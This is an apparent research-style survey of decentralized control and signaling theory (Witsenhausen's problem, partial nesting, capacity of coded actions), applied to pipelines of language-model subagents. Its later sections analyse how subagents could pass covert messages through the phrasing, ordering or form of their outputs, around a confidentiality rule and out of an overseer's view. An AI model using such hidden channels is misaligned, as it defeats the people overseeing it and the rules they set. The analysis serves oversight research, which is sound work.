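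In a partially nested team, the information behind an action has to reach other agents no later than the action's effects do, so agents don't all need to know everything. Ho and Chu describe two coupled systems whose controllers share all their past information with a one-step delay. This structure is partially nested because an action also takes one step to affect the other system. If a third system is coupled to the first only through the second, information passing between the first and third can arrive two steps late. In a chain of command, branches that don't affect each other don't need to communicate.

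Ho and Chu also consider a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player remembers its own observations but doesn't know the other's, so the information structure is not partially nested. The game still has linear optimal policies, which Ho and Chu attribute mainly to the absence of cooperation. An opponent who can infer what you know from your moves will use it against you, so the incentive to signal depends on sharing an objective, as teammates do.

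There is also a converse result for linear systems. *A Convex Information Relaxation for Constrained Decentralized Control Design Problems* (2017) uses a standard change of variables to describe the policies that the information structure allows. In those variables, the set of policies is convex, meaning that a blend of two allowed policies is also allowed, if and only if the structure is partially nested. A particular cost function can still have a simple solution when the structure isn't nested, because the result is only about the set of policies.

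### Sharing more can create a reason to signal

Giving agents more information can increase their incentive to signal. *Joint Communication-Control Strategy Optimization with Partially Nested Information Structures* (You and Zhang, 2026) shows this by starting with partially nested teams that have linear dynamics and quadratic costs, then letting the agents share additional observations and actions. In some cases the extra sharing makes the best policy nonlinear, and in others no best policy exists.

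An agent can have a reason to signal when a teammate sees its action but not the information behind it. Suppose an agent knows x and chooses a number u that has no effect on the system but incurs a penalty of u² for the team. If no one sees u, the agent sets it to zero. Now suppose a teammate who needs to know x can see u exactly. The agent can choose u = x/1000, and the teammate can multiply by 1000 to recover x. Dividing by a larger number makes the penalty as small as the team likes, but u = 0 would reveal nothing, so there is no best policy.

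A fixed schedule of extra sharing keeps the structure partially nested under two conditions, according to You and Zhang. Agents must never share actions that have no effect on the system, and every action that does affect it must influence at least one other agent's next observation. Nesting then already requires that other agent to know the information the action was based on.

The schedule must be fixed in advance because a decision about what to share can itself be a signal. A subagent that forwards a document only when the confidential file is troubling reveals that the file is troubling, even if the document is harmless. For teams that decide as they go, You and Zhang let the decision to share depend only on information that all the agents already have.

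### Signals that stay linear

Linear policies can signal, as a 1987 result by Bansal and Başar shows. In their model, the first agent sees x₀, which is normally distributed, and chooses a number a. The second sees a plus normal noise and chooses b. The second doesn't know x₀, so the structure is not partially nested. The cost is quadratic and may include the terms a², b², a·x₀, b·x₀ and a·b. They proved that if the a·b term is absent, the best policies are linear.

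Witsenhausen's problem fits this model if a is the state that the first controller leaves behind. Its cost is k²(a − x₀)² + (a − b)², and the second square contains the product −2ab. To remove the product, ask the second agent to estimate the original number instead, so that the cost becomes

k²a² + (x₀ − b)².

With the standard values again (k = 0.2, a standard deviation of 5 for x₀, and noise of variance 1), the cost is 25 if the first agent stays silent with a = 0, because the second can only guess zero. The best policy is a ≈ 0.98x₀, which sends the number almost unchanged and lowers the cost to 1.96. The team therefore has a strong incentive to signal.

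The proof uses information theory. If P is the mean square of a, the noisy reading can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + P) bits about x₀. No code can therefore get the mean squared error below 25/(1 + P), and a linear policy reaches this limit. The conclusion still holds if the cost includes a term in a·x₀. For a given P, the correlation between a and x₀ is strongest when a is a multiple of x₀, so the same linear policy minimizes both the error and that term.

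With the product term, the second agent has to match *a* itself, so the message is implicit and rounding can help. It doesn't always help, because Lu and Li proved that linear policies are best in some cases of Witsenhausen's problem, and those cases also have the product term.

The version without the product also has a threshold like the one in the four-summary game. The team minimizes the sum of k²P and 25/(1 + P). Raising P slightly above zero increases the first term by k² per unit and reduces the second by about 25 per unit, so signaling lowers the total cost only if k² is below 25. In general, the threshold is the variance of x₀ divided by the variance of the noise. The limit on how many bits a noisy observation can carry also applies to discrete messages, but the optimality of linear policies depends on the normal distributions and quadratic costs.

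### Moving the signal into the cost

Witsenhausen found another way to turn a dynamic team into a static one, and it works for many teams that are not partially nested. In the four-summary game, the second subagent would see a form drawn at random from the four, independently of everything else, instead of the actual summary. To compensate, the team would get 4 times its original payoff when the random form matches the one the first subagent chose, and 0 when it doesn't. The two match a quarter of the time, so every pair of policies has the same expected payoff as in the original game.

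The new team is static because nothing the first subagent does affects what the second sees. The incentive to signal remains, but it now comes through the payoff, because the first subagent's choice determines which cases count toward it. Yüksel and Saldi note that this conversion is always possible when observations come from a list of distinct values, such as words or files. It can fail for continuous quantities, for instance when one agent observes another's action exactly.

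For signaling, what matters is whether a team can be made static without changing its cost function. *Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies in Decentralized Stochastic Control* (2015) states that this is always possible for partially nested teams. Yüksel and Saldi extend the idea to what they call stochastically partially nested structures, where the probabilities allow the same conversion even though the downstream agent doesn't know everything the upstream agent knew. They interpret this conversion as meaning that the agents have no incentive to signal. If the cost is also convex in the actions, the team's problem is convex.

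Their example has two controllers, each responsible for its own system. Both controllers' actions affect a third system, and both get a noisy reading of it, so they could use it to send messages. But each controller has a better reading of its own system than the other does, and the cost depends only on how well each system performs separately. Neither has anything useful to tell the other, so the third condition fails, and the best policies are linear.

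The example depends on the cost as well as the information. Yüksel and Saldi's definition requires a conversion that works for every cost function, but their argument here relies on the cost splitting into one part per controller. *Optimal decentralized control of coupled subsystems with control sharing* (2011) considers a cost that doesn't split this way. Each control station runs its own subsystem and sees the other stations' actions. The subsystems are statistically independent once the shared actions are known, but each station still has an incentive to signal its local observation because the cost couples the subsystems.

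Yüksel and Saldi also show that both Witsenhausen's problem and the version without the product are nonconvex, so agents that improve their policies one at a time can get stuck. The same can happen in the four-summary game. If the second subagent ignores the form, the first should always use the preferred one, and the second then has no reason to look at the form. Neither subagent has a reason to start signaling alone, even though the team as a whole has a reason to signal.

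### What nesting means for discrete choices

Pipelines of language-model agents work with text, files and tool calls, so the useful part of these theorems is the part that doesn't depend on linear equations. The central argument about nesting survives. Suppose the first subagent knows z and chooses its action a from z alone, perhaps with some random sampling, and the second subagent also knows z. For any fact S about the world that the first subagent knows only through z,

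I(a; S | z) = 0.

Once the second subagent knows z, the choice of action reveals nothing more about S. Language models usually sample their outputs at random, so the second subagent might not be able to predict the exact wording, but it could learn nothing more from the wording than how the sampling turned out.

An action can still change what others learn without passing on private knowledge. A subagent that tests some code may expose a bug nobody knew about, so it has a good reason to run the test even if every agent has read the same files. *Dual Effect for Multi-Agent Stochastic Input-Output Systems*, a textbook chapter, separates these two effects for observations and actions of any kind. It considers systems in which fixed actions, chosen without using any observations, never change how much the agents can learn. If such a system is also partially nested, policies based only on the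 information available under fixed actions also leave every agent's information unchanged.

A two-agent example in the chapter shows why nesting matters. The first agent sees a number ω and chooses u, and the second sees only u − ω. If u is a constant that both have agreed on, the second agent can always work out ω. But if the first agent sets u equal to ω, the second always sees zero and learns nothing about ω. A policy that responds to private information can therefore erase information as well as transmit it.

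Nesting also affects how hard it is to find good policies. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) studies Dec-POMDPs in which agents learn both what to do and what to share. The problem is intractable in general when the structure before any extra sharing is not partially nested (the paper's term for partially nested is "quasi-classical"). For several partially nested examples that meet further conditions, the paper gives algorithms whose running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial. As in You and Zhang's continuous model, badly chosen sharing can break the nesting and make the problem hard again.

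A team is either partially nested or not, but the four-summary game also covers cases in between. If the second subagent learns the category with probability p, the incentive to signal shrinks steadily as p rises and disappears at p = 1. At p = 0.95, signaling benefits the team only if c is below 0.05. If the forms are equally good, so that c = 0, the team still gains 0.0375 on average from a code. A subagent that usually knows what its predecessor knew therefore has little to gain from a signal, but even a small gain is a reason to use one when c = 0.

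## Does an open channel make signaling unnecessary?

The simplest way to give a downstream agent information it lacks is to send that information over a link. If the first subagent in the ordering pipeline could forward the confidential file, the second would learn nothing new about the supplier from the first's choice of opening. The control theorist John Doyle raised this point about Witsenhausen's problem after a symposium at MIT in November 2009, and Grover and Sahai published a reply the next year.

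Doyle objected that engineers can usually install a link between controllers, so a problem that forbids one may be artificially hard. He also argued that the need for a code may come from how Witsenhausen measured performance, because under a different measure, linear policies are best even without a link.

### What a perfect link achieves

The first objection rests on Rotkowitz and Lall's *A Characterization of Convex Problems in Decentralized Control* (2006). They consider a chain in which one controller acts on its information, the action changes what a second controller measures, and the second responds. If K is a linear policy and G is the effect of actions on measurements, this chain is the product KGK. Rotkowitz and Lall call an information structure quadratically invariant if KGK is always a policy that the structure allows. Each controller is then already allowed to know directly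 anything it could learn through another's action, and finding the best linear policy is a convex problem. The condition holds when controllers send each other their measurements faster than the effects of their actions spread through the system.

This theorem compares linear policies only with other linear policies. *On Information Structures, Convexity, and Linear Optimality* (Rotkowitz, 2008) proves that quadratic invariance and partial nesting are the same condition wherever both terms apply. When a problem meets this condition and has normal variables and quadratic costs, the best linear policy is therefore the best policy of any kind. A perfect link gives the second controller x₀, which makes Witsenhausen's problem partially nested.

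Rotkowitz and Lall also show that the structure is never quadratically invariant if each controller sees only its own subsystem and any subsystem affects another. Subagents that work from private contexts and pass on only their output are in a similar position.

Grover and Sahai don't dispute the theorem, but they reply that no real link has unlimited capacity or perfect reliability, and that a very good one costs money to install and run. Yüksel's *Stochastic Nestedness and the Belief Sharing Information Pattern in Decentralized Control* makes a similar point about larger teams, where sharing enough information to make the problem tractable requires exchanging very large amounts of data without noise. Doyle's first objection therefore holds for a link that carries everything relevant, without error and in time, but this doesn't settle how far it holds for a worse link.

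### Scoring by the worst case

For the second objection, Doyle drew on Rotkowitz (2006), in *Linear Controllers are Uniformly Optimal for the Witsenhausen Counterexample*. Rotkowitz keeps Witsenhausen's equations but scores a policy by the ratio of the cost to the size of the disturbance:

(k²u₁² + x₂²) / ((x₀/σ)² + noise²).

The score is the highest value this ratio can reach across all starting states and all noise. Engineers call its square root an induced norm.

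The proof uses one unlucky case, in which the noise exactly cancels x₁, the state that the first controller leaves, so the second controller reads zero. The second controller must then do nothing, because it would also read zero if there were no disturbance, and acting then would make the ratio infinite. All of x₁ therefore remains as error. The ratio depends only on the fraction of x₀ that the first controller keeps, so a nonlinear policy gains nothing over a linear one. At k = 0.2 and σ = 5, the best fraction is about 18 percent, which ensures that the ratio never exceeds about 0.82.

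Grover and Sahai object that engineers usually know roughly how large the disturbances will be. The ratio makes no use of this knowledge, so a policy judged by it must handle noise of any size, even noise chosen jointly with the state to do the most harm. The ratio also gives a tiny error after a tiny disturbance the same weight as a huge error after a huge one. When Grover and Sahai instead put a known limit on the noise and scored policies by their worst loss, rounding beat linear policies by the factor of 1/k² described earlier.

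Dropping the division matters more than the other change. Even with a known limit on the noise, the ratio would still favor linear policies, because the unlucky case can occur at any scale, however small. The second objection therefore shows that a code's value depends on how the team is scored, but it doesn't apply to teams that maximize their average result, as the agents in a Dec-POMDP do.

Linearity is also an imperfect test for signaling. Rotkowitz cites a 1995 example by Anton Stoorvogel in which a nonlinear policy outperforms linear ones under another worst-case measure, even though the controller has all the information and there is nobody to signal to.

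### A noisy link

Shoarinejad, Speyer and Kanellakopoulos (2002), in *A Stochastic Decentralized Control Problem with Noisy Communication*, added a noisy link to Witsenhausen's problem and showed that the problem stays nonconvex. As the noise on the link grows without limit, the problem turns back into Witsenhausen's, and as the noise vanishes, linear policies become optimal. According to Grover and Sahai, Nuno Martins found in 2006 that between these extremes nonlinear policies can still beat linear ones, in some cases without using the link at all.

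A calculation at k = 0.2 and σ = 5 shows how this can happen. Suppose using the link adds nothing to the cost, and the link gives the second controller a reading of x₀ with noise variance 1, the same as in its reading of the state. The best linear policy then keeps about 69 percent of the state, and its cost falls from 0.96 to 0.41. But the four-step policy that Kron and colleagues found has a cost of 0.167 without a link. A linear policy could match that only if the link's noise variance fell to about 0.24.

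Under a linear policy, the link and the state give the second controller two noisy readings of the same number, and averaging them roughly halves the error. Grover and colleagues explain that the link mostly repeats the leading digits, which the second controller can already read from the state. They add that the advantage of nonlinear policies can be arbitrarily large for any fixed link quality. At k = 0.01 and σ = 500, the best linear policy with the link described above has a cost of about 0.5, more than 500 times that of rounding without a link.

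### Dividing the message between the link and the state

Martins's own policy rounded the state and also sent it over the link in linear form, so both routes carried the same leading digits. In a second paper from 2010, Grover and Sahai remove this duplication. They start with a simplified model in which the state is a binary number with five digits, b₁b₂b₃.b₄b₅. The digits are worth 4, 2, 1, ½ and ¼. Noise leaves the first two alone but randomly flips the other three, and the link can carry two digits without error. The controllers divide the work as follows:

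1. The state itself conveys b₁ and b₂. The second controller can read them despite the noise, so the first does nothing about them.
2. The link conveys b₃ and b₄, the most valuable of the digits that noise would corrupt.
3. The first controller's action sets b₅ to zero, so nobody needs to communicate it.

Suppose the state is 101.11, or 5.75. The first controller changes it to 101.10 and sends "11" over the link. If the noise flips the third and fifth digits, the second controller reads 100.11. It combines "10" from the reading, "11" from the link and the known final zero to recover 101.10 exactly, which it then removes.

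Sending b₁ and b₂ over the link would have wasted it. With no link, the first controller would have had to clear all three noisy digits, changing the state by up to 1.75 instead of 0.25. If the whole state lies below the noise level, the second controller can't read any digit reliably, so the link instead carries the leading digits and the action clears the rest.

For ordinary numbers, Grover and Sahai turn this into a rounding policy with labels, which they call binning. The first controller rounds the state to one of a set of closely spaced levels, labeled 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and sends that level's label over the link. The second controller picks the level nearest its reading among those with that label. An R-bit link allows 2^R labels, so levels that share a label are 2^R times as far apart as neighboring levels.

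If the earlier policy of rounding to multiples of 7 is modified to use two bits on the link, the levels can be 1.75 apart while those with the same label are still 7 apart. If x₀ is 5.0, the first controller moves it to 5.25 and sends the label 3. Noise of 1.6 then produces a reading of 6.85. The nearest level is 7, but the nearest one labeled 3 is 5.25, so the second controller still identifies the correct level.

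The finer spacing cuts the average effort cost by a factor of 16, from 0.163 to 0.010. Errors still add about 0.023, bringing the total to 0.033. Moving the levels slightly further apart, to a spacing of 2.125, makes errors rarer and lowers the total to about 0.017, a tenth of the best known cost without a link.

Grover and Sahai show numerically that when the link's power equals the variance of the state, the ratio of the cost of Martins's policy to the cost of binning grows without limit as power and variance increase together. Even at that power, a link that only repeats the state adds little, because the state can be observed almost as accurately without it.

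They also compare binning and a few simpler policies with a lower bound on the cost. When the controllers handle a very long list of states at once, they prove that the cost is within a factor of 64 of the optimum for every link capacity, and they find numerically that it is within a factor of 8. For a single state, they prove a constant factor for each fixed capacity, but not one that holds for all capacities.

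Identifying the level reliably takes both the label and the second controller's reading. In the example with levels 1.75 apart, someone who sees only the label can guess the state no better than someone who sees nothing, with an expected squared error of about 25 in both cases. The label's two bits describe the state's position within a stretch of length 7, but not which stretch it is in. Someone who sees only the reading knows roughly where the state is, but picks the wrong level about 38 percent of the time. With both, the error rate falls to about one in 2,000.

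### Links between subagents

Subagents that exchange text have a better link than the one Martins studied, because their messages normally arrive intact. If the link may carry everything the first subagent knows, and the second reads it all before acting, the nesting argument applies and the first has no private knowledge left to convey through its actions. A reason to signal is therefore more likely to come from limits on what the link may carry or how reliably the information gets through than from noise.

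In the ordering pipeline, the limit is the confidentiality rule, so giving the shared log more capacity would not change the incentive at all.

A link can also lose information, for example if the second subagent skips part of a long log. If the first subagent can't tell whether the file's risk category got through, the threshold of 1 − p from the four-summary game applies, where p is now the probability that the category got through.

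To add rationing to the same game, suppose the first subagent may also fill in a field with "yes" or "no". It can use the field to narrow the four categories to two, and the form of the summary to show which of the two is right. As in the earlier case where the second subagent already knew which two categories were possible, the field reduces the incentive to signal through the form by a third, but signaling is still worthwhile for any c below 1.

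Grover and Sahai note that a noiseless link of limited capacity can also represent the memory of a single controller. An agent that clears its context between steps and keeps only a short note has a similarly limited memory. If the note is too short to hold everything the next step needs, the agent has a reason to store some of the rest in how it leaves the files.

An overseer who reads only the link may learn little about what the agents convey. If the four categories are numbered 1 to 4 in order of rising risk, the team could use the field to show whether the risk is high (3 or 4) and the form to show whether the number is odd or even. It could also do the reverse, and then the overseer would learn only whether the number is odd or even, and the chance that the risk is high would still be 50 percent. Both arrangements earn the same reward, so the team's objective doesn't favor the one that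 the overseer can understand. In Witsenhausen's problem, the objective favors the less readable arrangement, because the state already conveys the coarse information and the link is more useful for carrying the fine detail.

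## How much can actions carry, and what does it cost the task?

An agent can send a message at no cost whenever several options serve the task equally well. Suppose each of n steps offers M such options and a teammate sees every choice. The agent can then produce Mⁿ different sequences with the same reward, and each can stand for a different message. The sequence can therefore carry

n · log₂ M bits.

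A sequence of twenty steps with four options at each step can carry 40 bits, enough to pick out one item from a list of about a trillion. If the number of options varies, the total is the sum of the bits from each step. A step with eight options adds three bits, and a step with only one option adds none.

This is an upper limit, which the team can reach only if its convention uses every option and the teammate knows which options the agent had at each step.

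### Paying for bits with worse actions

Many tasks also offer options that are only slightly worse than the best one. Suppose that one of two actions is best at each step, the other loses one unit, and the team tolerates an average loss of δ per step. The agent can take the worse action in a fraction δ of the steps, and its choice of which steps carries the message. For δ up to ½, the limit is

h(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ)

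bits per step, where h is called the binary entropy. An average loss of 0.05 allows about 0.29 bits per step.

The formula comes from counting sequences. There are about 79 million ways to place at most five worse actions among 100 steps, which is enough to encode 26 bits, or 0.26 bits per step. The rate gets closer to 0.29 for longer sequences.

Small losses give the most bits for each unit lost:

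| Average loss per step | Bits per step | Bits per unit lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 11.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 8.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.286 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

When an agent takes only one worse action in a thousand steps, the choice of step conveys almost 10 bits. Each worse action conveys far less if half of the actions are worse ones.

The same reasoning applies to the four-summary game if the first subagent writes many summaries. With a penalty of 0.2 for every form but the preferred one, using all four equally often carries 2 bits per summary and loses 0.15 on average. If the team tolerates an average loss of only 0.05, the first subagent can use the other three forms for a quarter of its summaries in total, split equally among them. That carries about 1.2 bits per summary, which is 60 percent of the bits for a third of the loss.

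These figures assume long sequences, actions that affect only the reward of their own step, and a teammate who sees every action exactly and knows which one was better. If the teammate misreads one action in ten, an average loss of 0.05 allows only 0.12 bits per step. Rare worse actions also no longer carry many bits for the reward they lose, because the teammate can't easily tell them from misreadings. At this error rate, no code can carry more than about 2.5 bits per unit of reward lost.

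### When actions change what happens next

In most tasks, an action affects the situations the agent faces later. A Markov decision process is the standard model of such a task for a single agent. At each step, the agent sees the state and takes an action, which earns a reward and determines the probabilities of the next state.

*Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2021) turned this model into a team problem. A sender receives a message unrelated to the task and then carries out the task. A receiver sees the full record of states and actions and guesses the message, and the team earns the task reward plus a bonus for a correct guess. The paper's smallest example has two equally likely messages and three actions, with rewards of 4, 3 and 0. If the sender always takes the best action, the team earns 4 plus half the bonus on average. If it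 uses the second-best action for one of the messages, the team averages 3.5 plus the whole bonus, so signaling gives a higher total when the bonus is above 1.

Sokota and colleagues link how much information a policy's actions can carry with the policy's entropy, the average uncertainty, in bits, about which action it will take. A policy that always takes the same action in the same state has no entropy and can't carry a message. Their method starts with a policy that trades some reward for more randomness, then uses the message, instead of chance, to choose between actions. The policy still takes each action as often as before, so its expected reward doesn't change. Sokota and colleagues sent black-and-white images without error through actions in the video game Pong and in Cartpole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, while scores stayed at or near the maximum.

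A teammate often sees only the results of actions. Wu, Chen and Gündüz (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, therefore assume that the receiver sees the states but not the actions. The environment then works as a noisy channel, with the action as its input and the next state as its output. They prove that the capacity, the highest rate at which the receiver can recover messages reliably, is the largest value that any policy can achieve for

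I(X; S⁺ | S),

where X is the action, S the current state and S⁺ the next one. This is the mutual information between the action and the next state for someone who already knows the current state. A sender could in principle base each action on the whole history, but Wu and colleagues show that the best policy can choose its action probabilities from the current state alone.

To include the task, they maximize the same quantity over policies whose average reward is at least V. This problem is convex, so a computer can find the true optimum. The resulting capacity C(V) is a concave function of the reward, so each additional bit reduces the reward by at least as much as the one before.

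One of their test games shows the shape of this trade-off. A wheel has three regions worth 5, 0 and −5, and at each step the agent spins it one region clockwise or counterclockwise. One spin in five fails and leaves the pointer where it was. The best policy moves back and forth between the regions worth 5 and 0, which earns 2.5 per step and leaves no freedom for a message. Solving the convex problem for this wheel gives the following limits:

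| Average reward per step | Capacity in bits per step |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 |
| 2.25 | 0.21 |
| 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.80 |

Giving up the first tenth of the reward allows about a quarter of the maximum capacity, while giving up the last half adds only about a fifth.

Capacity describes what is possible with very long messages. To test short ones, Wu and colleagues trained two neural networks, one to turn messages into actions and one to decode the messages from the states. Training rewarded correct decoding and penalized departures from a chosen target policy. With 12-bit messages on the wheel, the networks got about one bit in 86 wrong when sending half a bit per step, and about one in 35,000 when sending a fifth of a bit per step.

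Signaling reduced the reward much more in some games than in others. In "Catch the Ball", the agent moves a board under falling balls on a three-by-three grid. When every move succeeded, the networks sent one bit every five steps without error, and the average reward fell from 1.66 to 1.5. When one wrong bit in 10,000 was allowed, the reward was 1.6. In "Erratic Robot", the agent collects goods on a larger grid, and one move in five leads to an extra, unintended step. Error-free messages at the same rate cut the reward by 40 percent, from 0.753 to 0.45.

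The coding method causes the loss of reward in Catch the Ball, since the game allows messages at full reward. A new ball appears every three steps, and reaching any column takes at most two moves, so at least one move in three isn't needed to catch the ball. That move can carry at least a third of a bit per step without reducing reward. Including other harmless choices, such as whether to move now or one step later, raises the total to about 0.7 bits per step. The networks lost reward even at a much lower rate because training penalized any departure from one particular optimal policy, even when another action was just as good.

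Another test on the wheel fits this explanation. Wu and colleagues chose a target policy that picked its actions at random, taking one direction 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. The networks could then send a fifth of a bit per step, with about three wrong bits in a thousand, while performing almost as well as the target policy. Language models normally sample their outputs at random too, so they could also hide a message in their choices without necessarily lowering the average quality of their work.

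### The controlled system as a channel

In many control problems the state and the actions are continuous quantities. Chen and Gunduz calculate the price of a bit for a linear system with normally distributed noise and a quadratic cost, when both the controller and the receiver see the state exactly. Let J* be the lowest possible control cost per step and V the extra cost that the team tolerates. For a system with one state variable and one input, the capacity is

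C(V) = ½ log₂( 1 + V / (J* + R) )

bits per step. R is the penalty for effort that the controller would incur if it had to produce the system's noise itself, and it is zero if effort isn't penalized.

With R = 0, tolerating 5 percent more cost allows only 0.035 bits per step. Doubling the cost allows half a bit, and a full bit requires four times the original cost. A small deviation by the controller is hard to tell apart from the noise, so even the first bits don't come at a very low cost. As long as V is small, the number of bits is roughly proportional to it.

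The best policy adds a random-looking signal to the input that would be best for control alone, so engineers can design the controller and the code separately. If there are several inputs, the team should use the tolerated loss in control performance where it yields the most bits. If an input can vary in some direction that affects the state without worsening performance, the capacity is infinite, because the controller can make the signal in that direction arbitrarily large relative to the noise. This is the continuous counterpart of choosing freely between equally good options. When the controller and the receiver see the state only through noise, Chen and Gunduz can prove only a lower bound on the capacity.

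In these results, the message is unrelated to the task, so signaling can only raise the control cost. In the leader-and-follower problem that Chen and Gündüz published in May 2026, the message is the target, and sending it can lower the total cost. Both agents see the same states, so the leader can calculate the follower's estimate of the target. At each step, the leader sends only the remaining error, which the follower uses to correct its estimate.

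Chen and Gündüz prove that the variance of the follower's error shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step if the signal's power stays above a minimum and the leader's inputs can move the state in every direction. For example, a signal as strong as the noise carries half a bit per step for each state variable and halves the variance, so seven steps reduce a variance of 5 to about 0.04. If the leader can influence only some directions, it sends different parts of the message in turn, and the error still shrinks to zero over successive rounds.

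The simulations of the scheme used four state variables, three different targets and 50 runs per setting. In the first system, the leader could reach the target alone, but the cost was typically more than twice what it was when the follower knew the target from the start. Signaling brought the cost close to this lower bound. In a second system, the leader could not reach the target alone, and the system never reached it without communication. With signaling it did, again at a cost close to the lower bound.

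A simple rule that cut the signal's power by 12 percent at each step did nearly as well as an optimized schedule. In the first system, the follower learned the target more slowly under the optimized schedule than under the simple rule. A stronger signal would have let the follower learn the target sooner, but it would have disturbed the system more.

### Coordination through coded actions

Earlier work in information theory asked how closely two agents can match their behavior when one can inform the other only through its actions. Cuff and Zhao answer this for the guessing game in which only Alice knows the sequence of digits. If X is the digit, A is Alice's guess and B is Bob's, the pair can achieve a given pattern of play over a long game only if

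H(A | X, B) ≥ I(X; B).

The left side is the entropy of Alice's guess once the digit and Bob's guess are known, which measures how freely she can still vary her guess. The right side is how much Bob's guess reveals about the digit. Bob can therefore know no more about the digits than Alice can tell him by varying her guesses.

If Alice is always right, the left side is zero and Bob can only guess at random. The best balance gives a score of about 0.81, slightly below the 0.82 that Cuff and Zhao report. To reach it, Alice guesses wrong in about one round in eight, and so does Bob. Bob can get the same score by seeing only Alice's guesses after each round, without the true digits.

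*Coordination in Distributed Networks via Coded Actions with Application to Power Control* (Larrousse, Lasaulce and Bloch, 2015) extends this result to an agent that sees its partner's actions through noise. It applies the result to two radio transmitters that share a goal, only one of which knows how good the wireless channels will be. In a simple version, the informed transmitter uses high or low power in odd-numbered periods to signal which transmitter the next period will favor, and the two coordinate in even-numbered periods. A better code spreads the message over all periods. Larrousse and colleagues describe designing such a code as balancing the present payoff against the value of telling the partner what comes next.

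Zhao, Oechtering and Le Treust, in *Joint Communication and Control*, apply this kind of coding to the version of Witsenhausen's problem with a long list of states and a causal first controller, which can't look ahead. If that controller also sees the second controller's readings and the noise is low enough, the long-run averages of effort and error can both approach zero.

### How much a pipeline could carry

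How much a subagent can signal depends first on how much freedom it has in its outputs. Suppose the first subagent in the ordering pipeline writes a summary with four parts that can come in any order and ten sentences that each have two equally good phrasings. The order of the parts can carry log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, and the phrasings another 10. One summary could carry more than 14 bits, while naming one of four risk categories takes only 2. A fixed output format would leave less freedom.

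This amount adds up over the steps. A hundred such summaries could carry about 1,460 bits if the second subagent sees and remembers them all. If it starts each step with an empty context, it can use only the bits in the current summary.

Noise between the agents reduces how much information their actions can carry. If another agent paraphrases every sentence but keeps the order of the parts, the 10 bits in the phrasings are lost and the 4.6 bits in the order survive. If it instead switches one phrasing in ten at random, each sentence can still carry about 0.53 bits on average when the message is spread over many summaries. Later agents can't restore lost information, so a chain of agents can't deliver more than the link that carries the least.

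Finally, the amount of information the actions can carry depends on how much loss in score is acceptable. If a grader checks only whether the summary is accurate, none of these choices lowers the score. Suppose it instead deducts a point whenever a sentence uses the worse of its two phrasings. Across 100 summaries, or 1,000 sentences, an average loss of 0.05 points per sentence allows up to 286 bits. Even an average loss of 0.001 points, which might be too small to notice in the team's results, allows up to about 11 bits.

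## Why would a teammate's signal be hidden from an observer?

Witsenhausen's two controllers would perform just as well if an observer knew their signaling code. The theory so far therefore explains why a team's actions carry messages, but not why an overseer might fail to read them.

A teammate's signal may be hidden from an overseer for three reasons. The agents may have settled on one of many equally good codes, and the overseer doesn't know which. A rule may forbid them to disclose something their shared reward still depends on, so they convey it outside the open channel. Or the team may lose something when the overseer catches a signal, so it does better with signals the overseer misses. Only the third gives the team a reason to prefer concealment, and none of them requires a goal that conflicts with the overseer's.

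### Many codes work equally well

Suppose the four forms of summary in the four-summary game are equally good. The first risk category can then take any of the four forms, the next any of the remaining three, and so on, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 codes. Any of these codes earns the full reward if both subagents use it. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) sets up the same situation for language models, with four private states and four faithful summaries of one public report.

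An overseer may struggle to read the agents' code because of how they arrive at it. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that cooperative tasks generally have several optimal conventions, and that accidents such as starting conditions, randomness or biases in the training data decide which one emerges. An outsider who can't rerun the learning can generally check little more than whether the agents' behavior is one of the optimal ones. The code also need not follow a scheme an outsider would find natural. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (2024) shows that messages can be semantically arbitrary and still solve a signaling task optimally.

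Suppose the four categories are equally likely, and the overseer, who sees only summaries, considers all 24 codes equally likely. A given form stands for the lowest-risk category in six of the codes, the next category in another six, and so on. After seeing the form, the overseer still gives each category a 25 percent chance and so has learned nothing about that supplier.

The overseer learns much more from a hundred summaries. Summaries of suppliers in the same category share a form, so the overseer can sort the suppliers into four groups without knowing which category each group represents. The categories of a hundred suppliers amount to 200 bits, and the overseer lacks only the code that matches forms to categories, which is log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits.

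This gives little protection. If the overseer knows that each form stands for one category, a single matching file cuts the 24 possible codes to six, a file from another category cuts them to two, and a file from a third category leaves only one. An overseer who opened files at random would need 4.3 on average to identify the code. Even without files, the overseer could make a good guess if most suppliers were low-risk, because the most common form would then probably mean "low risk".

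Having more forms to choose from barely helps to hide the code. A summary whose four parts can go in any order has 24 possible forms, so there are 255,024 ways to give each of four categories a different form. But once the overseer has seen all four forms in use, there are only 24 ways to match them to the categories.

At first, the second subagent doesn't know the sender's code any more than the overseer does. Dineen and colleagues point out that if a sender and a receiver each choose a code at random, they will agree, on average, on only one state in four, no better than guessing. To read a signal that the overseer can't, the receiver must therefore have something the overseer lacks, such as feedback from earlier rounds or a sense, similar to the sender's, of which code is the obvious one. An overseer with both could read the signal too.

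### A rule that the reward leaves out

The ordering pipeline has a confidentiality rule, but the team's reward depends only on the order. Dineen and colleagues describe a higher-stakes case in which two agents coordinate a military evacuation. One has classified intelligence about enemy positions, and the other plans the routes but isn't cleared to see it. Both are rewarded when personnel get home safely. Sharing the intelligence would help, but it could expose the source that the rule protects.

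The argument holds only if the protected information would increase the team's reward by more than breaking the rule reduces it. In the four-summary game with equally good forms, a code raises the average reward from 0.25 to 1. If every disclosure reduced the reward by more than 0.75, whether or not anyone noticed it, the team would do best to stay silent. A rule that appears only in the agents' instructions doesn't reduce the reward when broken, so it restrains them only as far as they follow instructions for some other reason. How far language models do so is an empirical question.

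A rule like this moves the information from the shared log into the form of the summary, so searching the summary for any mention of the file finds nothing.

The rule still doesn't reward an unreadable code more than a readable one. If the overseer had a copy of the code but only watched, the team would still earn 1 and have no reason to change anything. Schroeder de Witt adds that harmful behavior is hard to rule out in practice when agents share a goal and face limits on what information may flow.

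### When getting caught costs something

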